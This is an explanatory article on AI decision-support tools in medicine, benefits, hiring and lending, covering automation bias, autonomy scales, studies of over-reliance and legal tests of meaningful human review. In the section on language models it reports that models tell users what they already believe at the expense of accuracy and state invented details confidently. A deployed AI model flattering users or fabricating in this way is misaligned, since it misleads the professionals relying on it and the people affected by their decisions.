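# Using AI decision-support tools: treating outputs as suggestions and reporting back what goes wrong

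## What decision-support tools do and who uses them

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a score, alert, ranking or recommendation about a case they must decide. A hospital doctor may see an estimate of a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before ordering treatment. A caseworker in a benefits office may open a claim that software has marked for closer checking. Recruiters, loan officers and judges in some courts use similar outputs. In all these jobs a person is responsible for the decision, at least formally, as when a doctor signs a prescription or a loan officer's name goes on a refusal.

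Decision-support tools raise two questions. The first is how users can still make the decision themselves when a recommendation is already on the screen, following it where it helps and departing from it where it is wrong. The second is how what they learn can be used to improve the tool. People who use a tool every day discover things its makers cannot easily know, such as that an alert keeps firing for patients who turn out to be fine. That knowledge can improve the tool only if it reaches someone who can change the software.

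### What appears on the screen

Outputs differ in how much of the decision they leave to the user. With a score, the user still has to choose what to do at each value. With an alert, someone has already chosen a threshold, and the user is alerted only to cases that cross it. A ranked list sets the order in which cases get attention, and so which get none if time runs out. A single recommendation names an action. Drafted text supplies the wording of a letter, a record or the decision itself, which the user then edits or signs. The examples below are invented but typical.

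| Output | Hospital | Benefits office | Recruiter | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Chance that a patient returns within 30 days | Probability that a claim contains an error | Match between candidate and job, 0 to 100 | Probability that a borrower defaults |
| Alert | Two prescribed drugs interact | Declared income differs from tax records | A required licence is missing | A transfer looks unusual |
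| Ranked list | Scans in order of urgency | Claims in order of review | Applicants from best to worst match | Overdue accounts to call first |
| Drafted text | Discharge letter | Letter explaining a refusal | Summary of an interview | Reasons for declining a loan |
| Single recommendation | Start antibiotics | Ask for proof of address | Invite to interview | Approve with a lower limit |

The same calculation can reach the user in several of these forms. Suppose a model gives each patient a risk between 0 and 1, and the hospital's software shows a warning above 0.8. The doctor can't tell 0.81 from 0.99, or 0.79 from 0.05. The absence of a warning is also an output, since a user who knows that the software warns about dangerous prescriptions may assume that a prescription without a warning is safe. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with medical students on a simulated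 prescribing system, found that participants made this mistake and also acted on false alerts.

### The four parties

Four parties have a stake in each output. The provider develops the tool or puts it on the market, the deployer uses the tool in its work, the end user sees the output and acts on the case, and the affected person bears the consequences of the decision.

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* gives the first two terms legal definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that builds a sepsis alert for its own wards is both provider and deployer, while a psychologist in private practice who subscribes to a diagnostic tool is both deployer and end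 user. The Act has no separate definition of the end user or the affected person, although its *Recital 13* recognises that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer.

Each party knows different things about the tool. The provider knows what data the software learned from, how it performed in testing and what changed in the last update. If it has many customers, it can also compare them. Little of this information reaches the deployer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, describes developers' information about their products as largely proprietary and information sharing between developers and deployers as fragmented. The deployer does receive the instructions for use, which set out the tool's intended purpose.

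The deployer has the records of its own cases, so it can look across all its users, link an output to what happened months later, and notice that a new blood-test machine arrived in the week the alerts doubled. It usually cannot inspect the model, and it cannot tell why a nurse dismissed a particular warning unless she wrote the reason down.

End users deal with the case directly. A doctor can see that a patient looks far sicker than her readings suggest, and a caseworker can learn by phone that two addresses belong to the same house. They also know why they followed or rejected the advice. But they see cases one at a time, and many never learn the outcome because the patient moves to another ward or a colleague takes over the file. The person affected by the decision knows the facts of their own life and can spot a false entry in the record, but may not know that software was involved.

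The evidence of a single fault can therefore be split among all four, so that none of them can diagnose it alone. Suppose a benefits tool flags a claimant for undeclared earnings because it has confused her with someone of the same name. She knows that she never held the second job. Her caseworker has seen three similar cases this month. The agency could find in its records that the tool mostly flags people with common surnames, but only the provider can see that the matching rule ignores dates of birth.

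### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. A driver shows it when she believes her satnav's arrival time despite the half-mile of brake lights ahead. Skitka defines two kinds of error that result from this bias in *Automation*, a report to NASA on her experiments. People make an error of commission when they follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. Both can happen with a spell-checker. A writer makes an error of commission if he lets it change a client's surname to a dictionary word when the right spelling is in the message above. He makes an error of omission if he sends a letter promising a meeting with "the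 manger" because the spell-checker didn't underline the word.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes both errors as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the professional's judgement to the algorithm. This fits omission especially well, because the user has handed over the job of looking without ever accepting a specific piece of bad advice.

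Over-reliance on a decision-support tool means accepting its advice when it is wrong, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when a driver who was given one bad route last month ignores an accurate warning about a jam and sits in it for an hour. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly, as when the same driver follows the satnav through an unfamiliar city but turns back at a flooded lane.

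In *Trust in Automation*, an influential review, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because doing the job by hand is faster. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that over-reliance can come from excessive trust, but also from user error or a wish to avoid responsibility for the outcome. Persuading a caseworker to trust a score less would not change her behaviour if she already doubts the score and follows it anyway.

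Lee and See also describe three aspects of how well trust fits a tool. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the tool and what it can do. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a user's trust falls only a little even if the tool goes from excellent to mediocre. Specificity is the degree to which a person trusts each part of the tool separately. For example, a bank's fraud software may be very good on card payments but weak on transfers between companies. An analyst with one general opinion of the software will trust it too little on card payments and too much on transfers. On this account, advising someone to trust a tool more, or to trust it less, is nearly useless without specifying the task.

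Researchers need two rates to measure appropriate reliance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measures how often physicians adopted correct advice when their own judgment was wrong, and how often they resisted wrong advice when their own judgment was right. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first rate and zero on the second, and someone who ignores the tool scores the reverse. The 46 physicians in the study scored about 64% on both.

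### Where the ideas came from

Most of this vocabulary predates present-day AI and comes from cockpits and control rooms. By the early 1980s, computers ran much of the routine work in chemical plants and power stations, while human operators watched and took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this division of labour undermines itself. Operators who no longer control the process lose the skill to do so, yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because conditions are then abnormal. Bainbridge also cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, she observed, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

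Bainbridge's strongest point is that if a plant installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, it makes little sense to ask the same people to judge whether the computer has decided well. She called this "an impossible task". Not all of her argument applies to an office or a clinic. A loan officer handles one application after another rather than watching a steady dial, so the half-hour limit has little relevance to that job. The concerns about fading skill and about checking a machine that usually does better are much more relevant.

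In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its standard terms, including misuse for over-reliance on automation and disuse for neglecting automation that would have helped. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm without considering how rare the condition is. If a condition affects 1 patient in 100, and an alarm catches every case but also goes off for 10% of healthy patients, staff will get about ten false alarms for each true one and will soon start ignoring the alarm. The third term, abuse, covers designers and managers who automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, without considering how well anyone can do it. Parasuraman and Riley thus assigned designers and managers part of the blame for operators' misuse and disuse.

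The term "automation bias" entered the literature through aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights that contained opportunities for both kinds of error. They used the term for the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully. Later writers mostly use it for the tendency behind the errors. In Skitka's experiments with students, those with an automated monitor did better overall than students without one, but missed more of the events that it failed to flag. Because the aids improved overall performance, nobody could simply recommend removing them.

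People sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. Lee and See recount how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Psychologists have separately studied this second reaction as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. People often forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. Other experiments have found that people prefer an algorithm's advice, so it isn't safe to assume that a new group of users will rely on a tool too much or too little.

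### What language models change

A scoring tool answers one question that its provider fixed in advance, such as whether a patient will return within 30 days. It takes the same kind of data for every case and produces the same kind of number. For many tools, the actual outcome is eventually known, so the provider or the deployer can check whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 20% do return.

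A language model, software that generates text in reply to a written request, accepts any question the user types. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the tools that examiners have previously allowed in exams. A book holds facts but does not apply them, and a calculator does not decide what to compute, whereas an AI assistant can often do the whole task. A doctor, for example, may receive the diagnosis, the reasons and the letter to the patient already written, with nothing left that forces her to think about the case.

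It also becomes harder to know how good the tool is. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that the systems fail at some tasks that look simpler than others they handle well, so a good answer to one question is weak evidence that the next answer will be good. They also report that these systems often produce answers that reflect the user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. A doctor who types in her suspected diagnosis along with the symptoms may get that diagnosis back even if it is wrong.

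A model may write that a diagnosis is "very likely" or give a percentage, but it generates these expressions of confidence as text, like the rest of its answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against presenting them as calibrated probabilities unless someone has validated them for the specific task and setting. Models also state invented details in the same even tone as correct ones. *Black Box Warning*, on the use of language models in infectious-disease medicine, argues that users easily overlook these inventions because people already tend to defer to automated aids.

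The contrast with scoring tools has limits, because a numerical score is not necessarily well calibrated. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that a normally reliable prediction model may confidently and wrongly predict a low cancer risk when a case is unlike those it learned from. A scoring tool answers a fixed question, so somebody can test how well it does, but deployers benefit from this only if they run the test.

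Providers commonly give a general warning that AI can make mistakes, but this doesn't imply an obvious action the way a smoking warning implies that people should stop. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a 2026 study of people looking for health information, found that risk messages changed how much people trusted language models but not how confident they felt in deciding when to rely on one.

Language models can also add another party, the company that supplies the model. The EU AI Act calls a company that builds another firm's model into its own product a downstream provider. A hospital's letter-writing tool may use a model from a company the hospital has no contract with, and an update to that model can change the letters overnight. Errors are also less likely to be recorded. Software can log a doctor's dismissal of a false alert, but when she corrects an invented dose in a drafted letter,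 no record of the error remains unless the system keeps the first draft.

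## Telling a suggestion from a decision

Whether an output is a suggestion depends on what happens before it affects somebody, whatever the provider calls it. Suppose a bank's software gives a loan application a score of 38. In one branch, a loan officer reads the score, phones the applicant about a gap in her income and approves the loan. In another, the software drafts a refusal for everyone who scores under 40, and an officer signs off the whole list at the end of the day. Both branches use the same model and call it "decision support", but a person makes a decision about this applicant only in the first branch.

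Such labels can be wrong. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, many of them described their recruitment tools as decision support, but the tools were often making the decisions without meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered to talk to the regulator, so we can't tell from the report how common the mistake is among employers in general.

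A good first check is what happens if the user does nothing. If a doctor ignores a sepsis alert and no treatment starts, the alert was a suggestion. But if the software orders a blood test unless someone cancels it within ten minutes, that order is a decision, because it takes effect without anyone approving it.

### From advice to action

The best-known scale for grading these arrangements has ten levels and appears in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). At level 1 the person works without help. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without first consulting the person.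 It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its programming calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of not responding. If a busy nurse never opens the message, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also separated four stages of work that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A sepsis alert may automate the first two almost completely and leave the other two to the doctor. So calling a product "level 4" means little unless you name the stage.

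*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a shorter scale for medicine, with five levels from A0 to A4. The examples in this table are invented, and all involve the same task, correcting a patient's low potassium.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The screen shows the latest potassium result beside the guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software recommends a potassium supplement |
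| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software fills in the order, and the doctor signs it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software places the order itself, within limits the hospital has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software adjusts the treatment for days as new results arrive |

The most important boundaries on this scale are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the software begins to prepare orders that are ready to execute, and a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for each case before release. At A3, that case-by-case authorisation is no longer required. The first boundary is easy to overlook because a doctor makes the final decision at both A1 and A2. But a doctor who writes an order must at least think of the drug and the dose, while she can approve a completed order with just a click.

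Liu and Liu classify each pairing of a task with an action within its workflow, rather than the product as a whole. One hospital system could therefore be at A1 for diagnosis and at A3 for appointment reminders. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly distinguishes drafting a set of orders for approval from placing an order autonomously, and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition. These are proposals. Nobody yet knows whether two people using the A0 to A4 scale would classify the same tool the same way, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of this.

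Utah may soon write a similar distinction into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state's AI office posted on 24 November 2026. Under the draft, an assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts before anyone reviews the case, and an integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Only assistive systems could operate without a special agreement with the state.

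The Utah draft is unusually specific about what doesn't count as meaningful review. It rules out checking only a sample of outputs, checking an output after it has reached the patient, and merely noting that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork. It also rules out set-ups where the clinician's silence lets the output through (level 6 on the older scale), and reviews by clinicians who are too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the case properly.

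### What the FDA counts as support

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to distinguish software that supports a decision from software that directs it. The FDA explains how it applies the exemption in guidance it reissued on 29 January 2026 (FDA, 2026). Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, and it must work with ordinary medical information such as test results and guidelines. It must support or advise a health professional rather than replace or direct her judgement. It must also let her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

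A list of treatment options, even a ranked one, generally counts as decision support, but a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction does not. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

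The exemption does not apply when a decision is urgent. The FDA reasons that a professional who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that time pressure increases automation bias. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble can fall under the concession, but software that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device, as does an alarm for sepsis or stroke. A commentary in National Law Review on the 6 January version pointed out that "time-critical" could cover much of health care.

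So that doctors can independently review a tool's suggestions, the FDA recommends that its provider describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, how the algorithm was developed and validated, and on what data. The output should also show what is missing or unusual in the individual patient's record. One FDA example is a tool that lists follow-up options after a routine mammogram. Its provider trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, the task isn't urgent, and the doctor makes the choice. The FDA still considers it a medical device because the doctor can't find out which parts of the record it used or what drove its recommendations, and she lacks the details about the data that she needs to judge whether the results apply to her patients.

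### Whether a person really took part

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when an organisation may leave a decision "solely" to software if the outcome has legal or similarly significant effects on the person concerned, such as the refusal of a loan (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. European data protection authorities said in 2017 that the rule still applies if a human gives the decision only a token review.

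Some automated outputs are clearly decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros for automatically suspending drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without adequate human review. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber plans to appeal. Cases where a person does appear somewhere in the process are harder to judge.

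**The UK.** Since February 2026 the UK has allowed most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards. Its law now treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance published on 31 March, lists five conditions for meaningful involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
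- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to meet these conditions for every person affected. The ICO therefore rules out ad hoc spot checks, which leave the unchecked cases with no human involvement. Review must also come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as review. In the ICO's example of acceptable practice, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning.

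This guidance is not final, so the five conditions could change, but the statutory phrase they explain is already in force. The ICO (2026) consultation closed on 29 May, and a list of ICO projects gives winter 2026 as the publication date. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026), and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November.

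A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 (C-634/21) that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if, in Rijo's account, the bank or landlord using it "draws strongly" on it. The Court was worried about a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, said it hadn't made a decision.

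From 1 January 2027, businesses in California will have duties when they use technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including hiring. The state's rules define human involvement as requiring a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

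Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include most tools for filtering or evaluating job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output in any case. A separate article requires deployers to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

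Article 14 was due to apply to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Parliament and Council agreed in negotiations on new dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also softened the duty to promote AI literacy among staff.

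### One shortlist under every test

Suppose 200 people apply for a job. Software from an outside company ranks them by how well they match the advertisement. The recruiter reads the top ten CVs, interviews those ten and hires one. She then presses a button that sends a rejection to the other 190, whose files she could have opened but didn't.

The table shows how each test would probably treat the two groups. The medical tests have no legal force in recruitment, so those rows are analogies.

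| Test | The 10 she interviewed | The 190 she never read |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Level 3: software narrows the options | Level 5: software sends rejections once she approves |
| Liu and Liu (analogy) | A1: advice | Closer to A3, as she authorised no individual case |
| Utah draft (analogy) | Meaningful review | No meaningful review |
| FDA (analogy) | Support, if she can review the basis of the ranking | The same |
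| ICO draft | Meaningful involvement, if she has the training and authority | Solely automated |
| SCHUFA ruling | Depends how far the rank shapes her choice | The ranking itself is probably the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk: oversight must be possible | The same |
| California | Human involvement | No human involvement |

The recruiter chose to interview ten people, but she did not make the decision about the 190 herself, because the software judged who would be in the ten. In the ICO draft's examples, a shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made a human decision, which its till merely applies, but a lettings platform that evaluates people's rental history and behaviour to decide who may rent is making a judgement about each of them.

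This case also shows a weakness in asking what happens if the user does nothing. A recruiter with 200 CVs and one free afternoon would leave some unread even without software, but the ranking determines which ones. The applicant in 150th place gets no second chance to be noticed, whereas a patient without a sepsis alert still sees doctors and nurses who may notice that he is ill.

She could change the result without changing the software by reading all 200 applications. At three minutes each, that would take ten hours, and the ranking would only set the order in which she read them. Reading a random 20 of the lower 190 would be a sensible way to check whether the tool misses good people, but under the UK draft the other 170 would still have received automated decisions. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a law firm's commentary, warns that a recruiter who simply validates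 an algorithm's ranking is not meaningfully involved either. The employer could instead accept that the software is deciding. In the UK, the employer would then have to tell candidates so, and let them contest the result and ask for a human to review it.

### Where the tests disagree

The tests in the table give different results mostly because they examine different things. The FDA criteria and Article 14 concern the tool's design and intended use, so the provider can satisfy them before anyone uses the tool. The UK, Californian and SCHUFA tests depend on what people do with the output. A ranking tool with clear explanations and an override button could meet Article 14 even in an office where nobody looks past the tenth name.

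The tests also differ on what approval means. The ten-level scale puts the recruiter's single click at level 5 because a person approved the action. On the newer clinical scale, the same click doesn't count as approval because it was neither informed nor specific to a case. The newer scale is more useful here for judging who decided, because it distinguishes 190 considered rejections from one click.

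A subtler conflict arises when a conscientious person nearly always agrees with the tool. A loan officer might read every file, understand the score, have full authority to depart from it, and still follow it in 98% of cases. She seems to meet the UK conditions, but the bank arguably draws strongly on the score, which could make the score itself a decision under the SCHUFA ruling. Her agreement rate can't show whether the score is a suggestion or a decision, because either an excellent score or a lazy officer could produce it. To tell, one would need to know what she does when the score is wrong.

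Smaller differences matter in practice. A recruiter who knows that a score of 80 means a strong match, but not how the software calculates it, could meet California's requirement to interpret the output. Under the UK draft, she should also understand the system's logic. But California also expects her to analyse any other relevant information, such as a covering letter the software never processed, while the UK condition refers to the data and factors behind the decision.

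Software can fail the FDA test and still leave the decision to its user. Software that reads a scan and gives a doctor a ranked list of possible diagnoses is a regulated device simply because it analyses an image, but the doctor may weigh that list as carefully as any other advice.

### Does the word "suggestion" mainly protect providers?

A sceptic could say that this careful language serves the companies selling the tools. Under the FDA's criteria, software can avoid device regulation if it supports a doctor's decision rather than directing it, so a provider has a reason to write "for your consideration" on the screen. Several of the agency's examples of acceptable software include the condition that a professional should review, revise and finalise the output. In National Law Review, the law firm Katten advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to follow the FDA's clarifications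 and invest in labelling and interfaces that support independent judgement. If the software's advice turns out to be wrong, the provider can blame the doctor who accepted it.

Calling an output a suggestion makes very little difference by itself. The mammogram tool left the choice to the doctor and still failed, because its provider hadn't disclosed enough for her to check it. Katten also advises building a tool that a doctor can question. Under the AI Act, a tool that evaluates job applicants is high-risk whether its provider calls the result a recommendation or a decision. SCHUFA lost its argument that it only supplied a number.

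This reply is convincing for the EU but weaker for the United States and the UK. The FDA judges what providers intend and disclose, and its guidance is non-binding. A tool can meet the FDA's criteria even if doctors on a crowded ward accept everything it recommends. The UK test does cover how people use a tool in practice, but when a recruiter approves a ranking without scrutiny, the resulting duties fall mainly on the employer, and the provider that sold the tool as decision support may face no consequence beyond the customer's dissatisfaction.

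Users therefore need enough information to review a tool's output independently, and in American health care one source of it is about to shrink. Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December 2026 a federal rule will no longer require certified health-record systems to disclose how developers built a predictive tool and how well it performs. Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain that information themselves before using a tool. Elsewhere, a doctor may have to rely on whatever the tool's provider chooses to publish. If that is too little to check a recommendation, calling it a suggestion doesn't help her.

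## Recognising over-reliance and under-reliance

A doctor who follows wrong advice doesn't know at the time that it is wrong, so neither she nor her manager can count these mistakes by watching ordinary work. Researchers count them by planting errors in a tool's output, or by using cases whose answers they already know.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of over-reliance, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. The researchers gave half the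 physicians the model's recommendations unaltered and, for the other half, inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The correct diagnosis came first on the list in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the cases that contained them by about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

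The trial was small and used written case descriptions rather than real patients. Its error rate was also artificial, and a doctor who meets a mistake in every second case has more reason to be suspicious than one who meets a mistake once a month. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much the training helped, only that it didn't eliminate over-reliance. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The team has since tested a behavioural nudge with 72 physicians and a newer model, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

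Doctors may also keep following a tool after seeing evidence against it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) used an online survey platform to recruit 223 people who said they were physicians, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. Each participant decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 invented patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the classification was meaningless. After each decision, the screen showed whether the patient had recovered, so participants could have discovered this.

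| | Drug works equally for all | Drug works for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0 to 100) | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" (0 to 100) | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

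Part of the reason may be that participants' own choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the typical participant treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and left three untreated, far too few to show how such patients do without the drug. This explanation is weaker for the second experiment, where the typical participant left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover anyway, yet still rated the drug as moderately effective.

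These participants had a label and an outcome, without the test results, patient history and colleagues that real doctors can consult. Vinas and colleagues also did not say whether anyone had validated the AI system, and participants may reasonably have assumed that somebody had.

Specialists make similar errors on a routine task with a working tool. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, 25% being the minimum needed for one kind of DNA sequencing. The predictions were very accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

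With the AI, the experts' average estimate moved closer to the truth. But in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of this error between 6% and 11%. Correct predictions led experts to correct a wrong answer in only 29 assessments.

The 7% is a share of all the assessments, including those where the prediction was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong predictions must be higher. However, some of the 38 might have changed their answers anyway, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. No group repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how many.

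*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) brought the problem to radiologists' attention. In the study, 27 radiologists rated breast images on the standard scale of cancer suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the very experienced. The 20% and 46% figures cover only cases with wrong suggestions, so they are not comparable with the pathologists' 7%. The radiologists also did not read the same images unaided, so it is unknown how many they would have misjudged without the suggestions.

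In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that each kind of harm from relying on AI has been shown only in one study or in studies with weak designs, so nobody yet knows how big the harm is or how long it lasts. That seems right about the size of the harm, but its existence is harder to doubt because studies have found it with different tools, tasks and kinds of doctor.

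Recruiters can over-rely on AI too. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each CV and more often chose the candidate the AI recommended. An employer who upgrades a screening tool may gain less than the tool's improved accuracy suggests, because staff check it less.

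### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result from Qazi and colleagues shows an effect that wrong information from any source could have. A physician who reads a confident but mistaken note from a senior colleague might do just as badly, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial cannot rule this out because its registration, *Trust or Verify*, describes two groups that both receive advice from a language model and differ only in the planted errors.

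It also had no group working without advice. The 14-point gap between physicians who saw errors and those who had good advice may therefore combine the loss of helpful advice with the harm of being misled. The wrong advice left physicians no worse off than working alone if they would have scored 73% on these cases unaided, but it did substantial harm if they would have scored 85%.

A trial with five groups would settle both points. Two groups would get advice under the AI's name, one with errors and one without. Two more would get the same text under the name of an experienced colleague, and the last would get no advice. If the errors lowered scores by, say, 14 points under either name, the problem would be wrong information, and the critics would be right. If they lowered scores by 14 points under the AI's name but 6 under the colleague's, the AI label would account for the other 8. Comparing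 the groups given errors with the unaided group would show whether bad advice is worse than none.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) compared how far people in the Netherlands followed a prediction from an algorithm and an equivalent one from a human expert. Its three studies involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants respectively, and none found that people followed the algorithm more. In the second study, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which had made the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm notorious.

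The experiments by Vinas and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their earlier version, with ordinary internet users, did not prominently describe the classification as AI-based, and participants trusted it just as stubbornly.

In national security, whether advice comes from an AI system or a human seems to affect people differently depending on their experience and knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge leaned towards over-reliance, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the pattern may differ for trained officers.

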